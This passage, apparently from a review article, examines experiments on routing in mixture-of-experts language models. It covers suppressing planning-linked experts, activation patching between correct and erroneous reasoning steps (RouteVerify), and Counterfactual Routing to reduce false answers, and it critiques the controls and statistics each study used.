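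None of these labels concerns correctness. A sentence that derives a result counts as execution whether the result is right or wrong. Even "reflection" refers to doubt that the model has written down, which may differ from any internal estimate of being wrong. A single language model assigned the labels, and the study reports no check against human annotators.

### Suppressing the experts linked to planning

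Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have reached it. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this by changing the routing. They listed the experts that the router selected unusually often for each label, then set some of those experts' scores just below the lowest score in the layer, so that other experts ran instead. They used separate development problems to choose which experts to suppress.

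In tests of four models on four benchmarks, this shortened the output in all 16 cases, by a median of 30.4% and at most 63.3%. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Asking the model to be concise shortened the output less in every case. Suppressing random sets of the same size lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 cases, so not every disturbance to the router shortens it. However, the random sets weren't selected on development problems in the same way. The best of many random sets might also have shortened the output, so the comparison doesn't show how much the link to planning matters.

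The labels poorly predicted the effect of suppressing an expert. On 100 competition problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing reflection experts made solutions 5% longer, though it might have been expected to shorten them by cutting repeated checks. Suppressing planning experts made solutions 22% shorter, and suppressing execution experts made them 52% longer.

Suppressing the planning experts changed what the model planned to do next, but didn't stop it from planning. The researchers had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B continue from 314 points after it had first reached an answer, with and without the suppression. Among the continuations they could classify, the unmodified model's first plan was to try a new approach 23 times and to wrap up 23 times. With suppression, those counts were 11 and 68. When the suppression was brief, the postponed check tended to come back afterwards.

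These experiments strongly support the second claim. They only partly support the third, because the readable label helped locate useful experts but didn't predict their effect. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that an expert's association with a behaviour doesn't establish what the expert controls. They also found that boosting experts didn't reliably improve accuracy.

### Exchanging activations between right and wrong steps

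*RouteVerify* tests all three claims together, and its label is correctness. The researchers used 290 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The two solutions in a pair are identical up to a certain step, where one continues correctly and the other makes its first error. Each model had to judge that step as CORRECT or INCORRECT. The researchers measured the judgment by a margin:

M = log-probability of INCORRECT − log-probability of CORRECT

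Both terms are per-token averages because the two words can have different numbers of tokens. A positive margin means the model leans towards INCORRECT.

The researchers then patched activations from one solution, the donor, into the model's run on another, the receiver. They replaced the router logits, the output of the routed experts, or the residual stream after the MoE layer. When they replaced the logits, the model selected and weighted experts by its usual rule, and those experts still processed the receiver's activations.

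The first of their two measures, T, uses both solutions in a pair. Let C be the solution with the correct step and E the one with the error, and let M(C←E) be the margin for C after it receives activations from E:

T = ½ [ (M(C←E) − M(C)) − (M(E←C) − M(E)) ]

T is positive if, on average, the exchange moves each judgment towards the donor's label. This can happen because the judgment follows the donor's correctness, or merely because the intervention makes both judgments less decisive.

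The second measure, D, rules this out by keeping the receiver fixed. It compares an erroneous donor E′ with a correct donor C′, both from another problem:

D = M(r←E′) − M(r←C′)

Here r is the receiver. The researchers average D over the correct and the erroneous receiver. If D is positive, an erroneous donor makes the model lean more towards INCORRECT than a correct donor does, on the same text.

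The invented margins below show the difference. For simplicity, donors from the same problem and donors from another problem have the same effect in this example.

| | Original margin | After a correct donor | After an erroneous donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, correct receiver | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Case 1, erroneous receiver | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case 2, correct receiver | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
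| Case 2, erroneous receiver | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In both cases, an erroneous donor moves the correct receiver from −2.0 to −0.5, and a correct donor moves the erroneous receiver from 2.0 to 0.5. T is therefore ½ × (1.5 + 1.5) = 1.5 in both. But in case 1 any replacement would have weakened the judgment equally, whether the donor was correct or erroneous, so D is 0. In case 2 only a donor with the opposite label has an effect, so D is 1.5.

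### Correctness in the router logits

The researchers tested nine MoE models. In the table, T and the router D come from replacing the logits in every MoE layer at every token of the step. The residual D comes from replacing the residual stream in one layer, at the step's last token. The margins have different scales in different models, so the sizes of T and D aren't comparable between rows.

| Model | AUROC of router probe | T, router | D, router (95% interval) | D, residual stream |
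|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.884 | 1.576 | −0.085 (−0.187 to 0.017) | 0.660 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.815 | 0.347 | 0.011 (−0.028 to 0.049) | 0.013 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.818 | 0.231 | −0.013 (−0.036 to 0.011) | 0.168 |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.826 | 0.221 | 0.013 (−0.005 to 0.030) | 0.131 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.831 | 0.143 | −0.003 (−0.013 to 0.007) | 0.071 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.868 | 1.208 | 0.221 (−0.011 to 0.455) | 0.715 |
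| OLMoE-1B-7B | – | 0.185 | 0.016 (−0.038 to 0.071) | 0.148 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.801 | 0.297 | 0.070 (0.018 to 0.123) | 0.119 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.860 | 0.428 | −0.005 (−0.039 to 0.029) | 0.196 |

The first claim holds in all eight models with a probe result. The router logits of one layer separate correct from erroneous steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. Part of this signal is also in the wording, since a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the step reached about 0.74. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the word-based classifier did about as well as the routing features (0.795 against 0.777).

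Some of the signal is also in logits that have little or no effect on the output. Probes that read only the gate weights of the selected experts reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.79, below the router logits in every model. Probes that read only the list of selected experts, tested in two models, reached 0.70 and 0.67. A detector that reads all the logits can therefore use information that routing does not pass to the experts.

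### Large effects that ignore correctness

The second claim holds in all nine models when the logits are replaced in every layer. This gave a positive T in each model and reversed 6% to 23% of the verdicts. Random changes of the same size reversed 3% to 11% and gave a smaller T in every model, though only barely in OLMoE. Replacing the logits in a single layer had little effect, at most 5.9% of the effect of replacing that layer's residual stream.

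The evidence for the third claim is much weaker. When one layer's logits were replaced, D was indistinguishable from zero in all nine models, even though the replacement changed the selected experts in about 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and donor. When the logits in all layers were replaced, D was clearly positive only in gpt-oss-20b.

Even that result could be due to chance, because the researchers didn't correct for testing nine models. If D were truly zero in all of them and the tests were independent, at least one interval would lie entirely above zero about 20% of the time. The tests share the same solutions, so the figure is only a rough guide.

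If the routing effect depended entirely on the donor's correctness, as in case 2, D would be about as large as T. In six models, even the upper end of the interval for D is below 15% of T. The intervals for Gemma and OLMoE are too wide to rule out D being a sizeable share of T. In gpt-oss-20b, D is about 24% of T. The larger gpt-oss-120b has a higher T but a D close to zero, so a stronger reaction to routing doesn't imply a stronger dependence on correctness.

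Most of the results resemble case 1. After the exchange, the average gap between the margins for correct and erroneous steps shrank to between 33% and 66% of its original size. A model seems to judge less sharply when it processes a step with a route recorded on other text. Donors from unrelated problems moved the judgment even more in eight models, although they also changed the router's scores more. To judge a text well, the model may need a route that suits it, without using the route as a sign of whether the text is correct.

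### Checking that D can detect correctness

D was positive for the residual stream in eight of the nine models, all except Qwen3.6, on both correct and erroneous receivers. The measure can therefore detect a dependence on correctness where there is one, which makes a router D near zero more informative. The contrast with the router doesn't show that routing is unimportant, because replacing the residual stream changes much more of the computation than replacing router logits does.

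The results for the experts' outputs may help explain the difference. Replacing the output of one MoE layer gave a positive D on both kinds of receiver in five models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM, Gemma, OLMoE and gpt-oss-120b. This replacement brings in both the donor's choice of experts and what those experts computed from the donor's text, while replacing the logits brings in only the choice. If so, correctness reaches the judgment mainly through the changed input rather than through rerouting, the two parts of a layer's response separated earlier.

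The two donors in D differ in wording as well as correctness. The researchers therefore ran a placebo test with two donors that had the same label but different wording. They used the word-based classifier to decide which donor looked more like an error, then checked whether that donor pushed the residual-stream judgment further towards INCORRECT. If it did, wording alone could produce a positive D.

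Six of the eight models the researchers could test passed. Qwen3.6 failed because it had no clear D to begin with. In OLMoE, the placebo effect was 0.111 and the real D on the same pairs was 0.169, so wording could account for about two-thirds of the effect. Five models passed when the researchers instead ranked the donors by word count, or when they used total log-probabilities for the margin. They conclude that the residual effect goes beyond this measure of wording, but they don't claim to have isolated correctness.

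### The limits of the comparison

The researchers describe several other limits. Inserting activations from another run can put a model in a state it would never normally reach. The experiment replaces whole sets of logits, so it can't identify individual experts that respond to errors. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove there is no effect. The nine models are also not a random sample of MoE models.

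OLMoE could hardly do the task. It recognised only 13% of the erroneous steps and never called a correct step wrong, so its near-zero router D is weak evidence about models that can judge reasoning well. Gemma was the most accurate of the nine, at 79%, but its router D becomes clearly positive when the scoring uses total instead of average log-probabilities.

Most of the evidence also comes from errors in a benchmark built to test error detection. The researchers tried naturally occurring errors with three models and 64 pairs. Replacing the residual stream again had more effect than replacing the router logits in one layer, but they didn't measure D for these errors.

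The study included no dense models, although the residual-stream test would work on one unchanged. Running the test on dense and MoE models from the same family would show whether the judgment depends on correctness in the residual stream to a similar degree in both. Without that comparison, the positive residual D is a finding about MoE models only, and its resemblance to results from dense models is inferred.

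The gap between readable and used information also appears outside routers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear probe on hidden states detected faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, but four kinds of intervention failed to correct it. Inserting hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones made the text incoherent and cut accuracy to zero. The paper calls the signal diagnostic, not causal. The positive residual D in *RouteVerify* is consistent with this, because shifting a judgment about a step is much easier than repairing the solution.

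### Changing the experts to reduce false answers

In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) changed which experts models use, aiming to reduce false answers. They argue that routers learn to favour common patterns, so an expert that holds a rare fact may get a low score when the model needs it. They call such experts dormant. Their method, Counterfactual Routing (CoR), needs no further training and keeps the total number of experts run per token about the same.

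CoR first sets how many experts each layer runs. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 tokens of general web text and compared the 10% that the model predicted worst with the 10% it predicted best. They increased each layer's output by a tenth and measured how much the loss rose on each group. Layers that mattered much more for the hard tokens got more experts, and the others got fewer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, if the ratio of the hard-token rise to the easy-token rise was twice the average, the layer would get 16 experts instead of the usual eight. At half the average, it would get four.

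CoR then changes which experts the router selects. On each hard token where an expert normally ran, Hu and colleagues removed the expert, shared its probability among the others and measured the rise in loss. The average rise, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the layer, is the expert's importance. The new selection score is

score = router probability + 0.1 × importance

An expert with a probability of 0.01 and an importance of 0.9 scores 0.10, so it overtakes one with a probability of 0.04 and an importance of 0.2, which scores 0.06.

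Hu and colleagues describe this as a subtle adjustment that matters only when the router is uncertain. But with 128 experts, the average router probability is below 0.01, so a bonus of up to 0.1 can easily outweigh the router's preference among all but its top choices. CoR also gives every token the same bonus, regardless of which rare fact the current question needs.

The importance scores are based on little data. A tenth of 1,000 tokens is 100, and an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on about six of them. The scores also measure how much an expert helps on tokens where the router already selects it, not how much it would help on other tokens.

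The table shows the results as averages of six scores, three of which come from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Usual routing | CoR | Mean gain, TruthfulQA | Mean gain, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.01 | 49.95 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.12 | 43.57 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.58 | 35.49 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

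The average gain is 3.1 points, but two of DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores account for about half of it. Outside TruthfulQA, the average gain is about 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using a held-out part of TruthfulQA, and they give no confidence intervals. A larger model, TeleChat3-105B, improved by 0.9 to 1.7 points on the four scores they measured. General abilities stayed about the same, though DeepSeek's score on school mathematics fell from 20.0 to 17.5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 36.2 to 34.6.

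The control with random experts did worse than the usual routing on every test, as expected of a method that ignores the router. A more informative control would keep the router's probabilities and the size of the bonuses but shuffle the importance scores among the experts. If shuffled scores gave similar gains, the benefit wouldn't come from identifying important experts.

Hu and colleagues also tried two existing methods designed for dense models: DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers, and ITI, which shifts activations in a direction associated with truthfulness. Neither changed the average for any of the three models by more than 0.4 points. Hu and colleagues think these methods act too late, after the router has left out the experts that hold the answer. That is plausible, but they didn't run either method on a dense model under the same conditions, so they can't attribute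 the weak results to routing.

### Why better routes don't contradict RouteVerify

CoR and *RouteVerify* can both be right. CoR tests a version of the second claim, that a different choice of experts can make answers more accurate. It doesn't read an error signal from the router, and its bonuses don't depend on whether the current answer is right. *RouteVerify* tests whether the model uses the correctness information in the router's scores when it judges a step. A model could answer better with other experts without using that information.

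*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that better routes exist. The researchers sampled alternative routes for the same token, each with the same number of experts, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE. They scored each route by the probability it gave to the next token of a verified solution. The router's choice was good on tokens where the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, there were consistently better routes than the one the router selected.

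Their explanation is that training scores only the route the model takes, so a router that picks a mediocre route gets no signal that another would have been better. This supports the premise of CoR, but finding a better route once the right token is known is much easier than choosing it in advance.

The results also suggest that router scores could help to predict errors because poor routes cause some of them. This could happen if the router chooses poorly mainly on uncertain tokens, even if the model never uses the scores to assess its output. One could test this by replacing the routes on uncertain tokens with better ones and checking whether both the errors and the router-based detector's warnings become less frequent. Measuring calibration in the same experiment would show whether better routes also bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy or only make it more confident.
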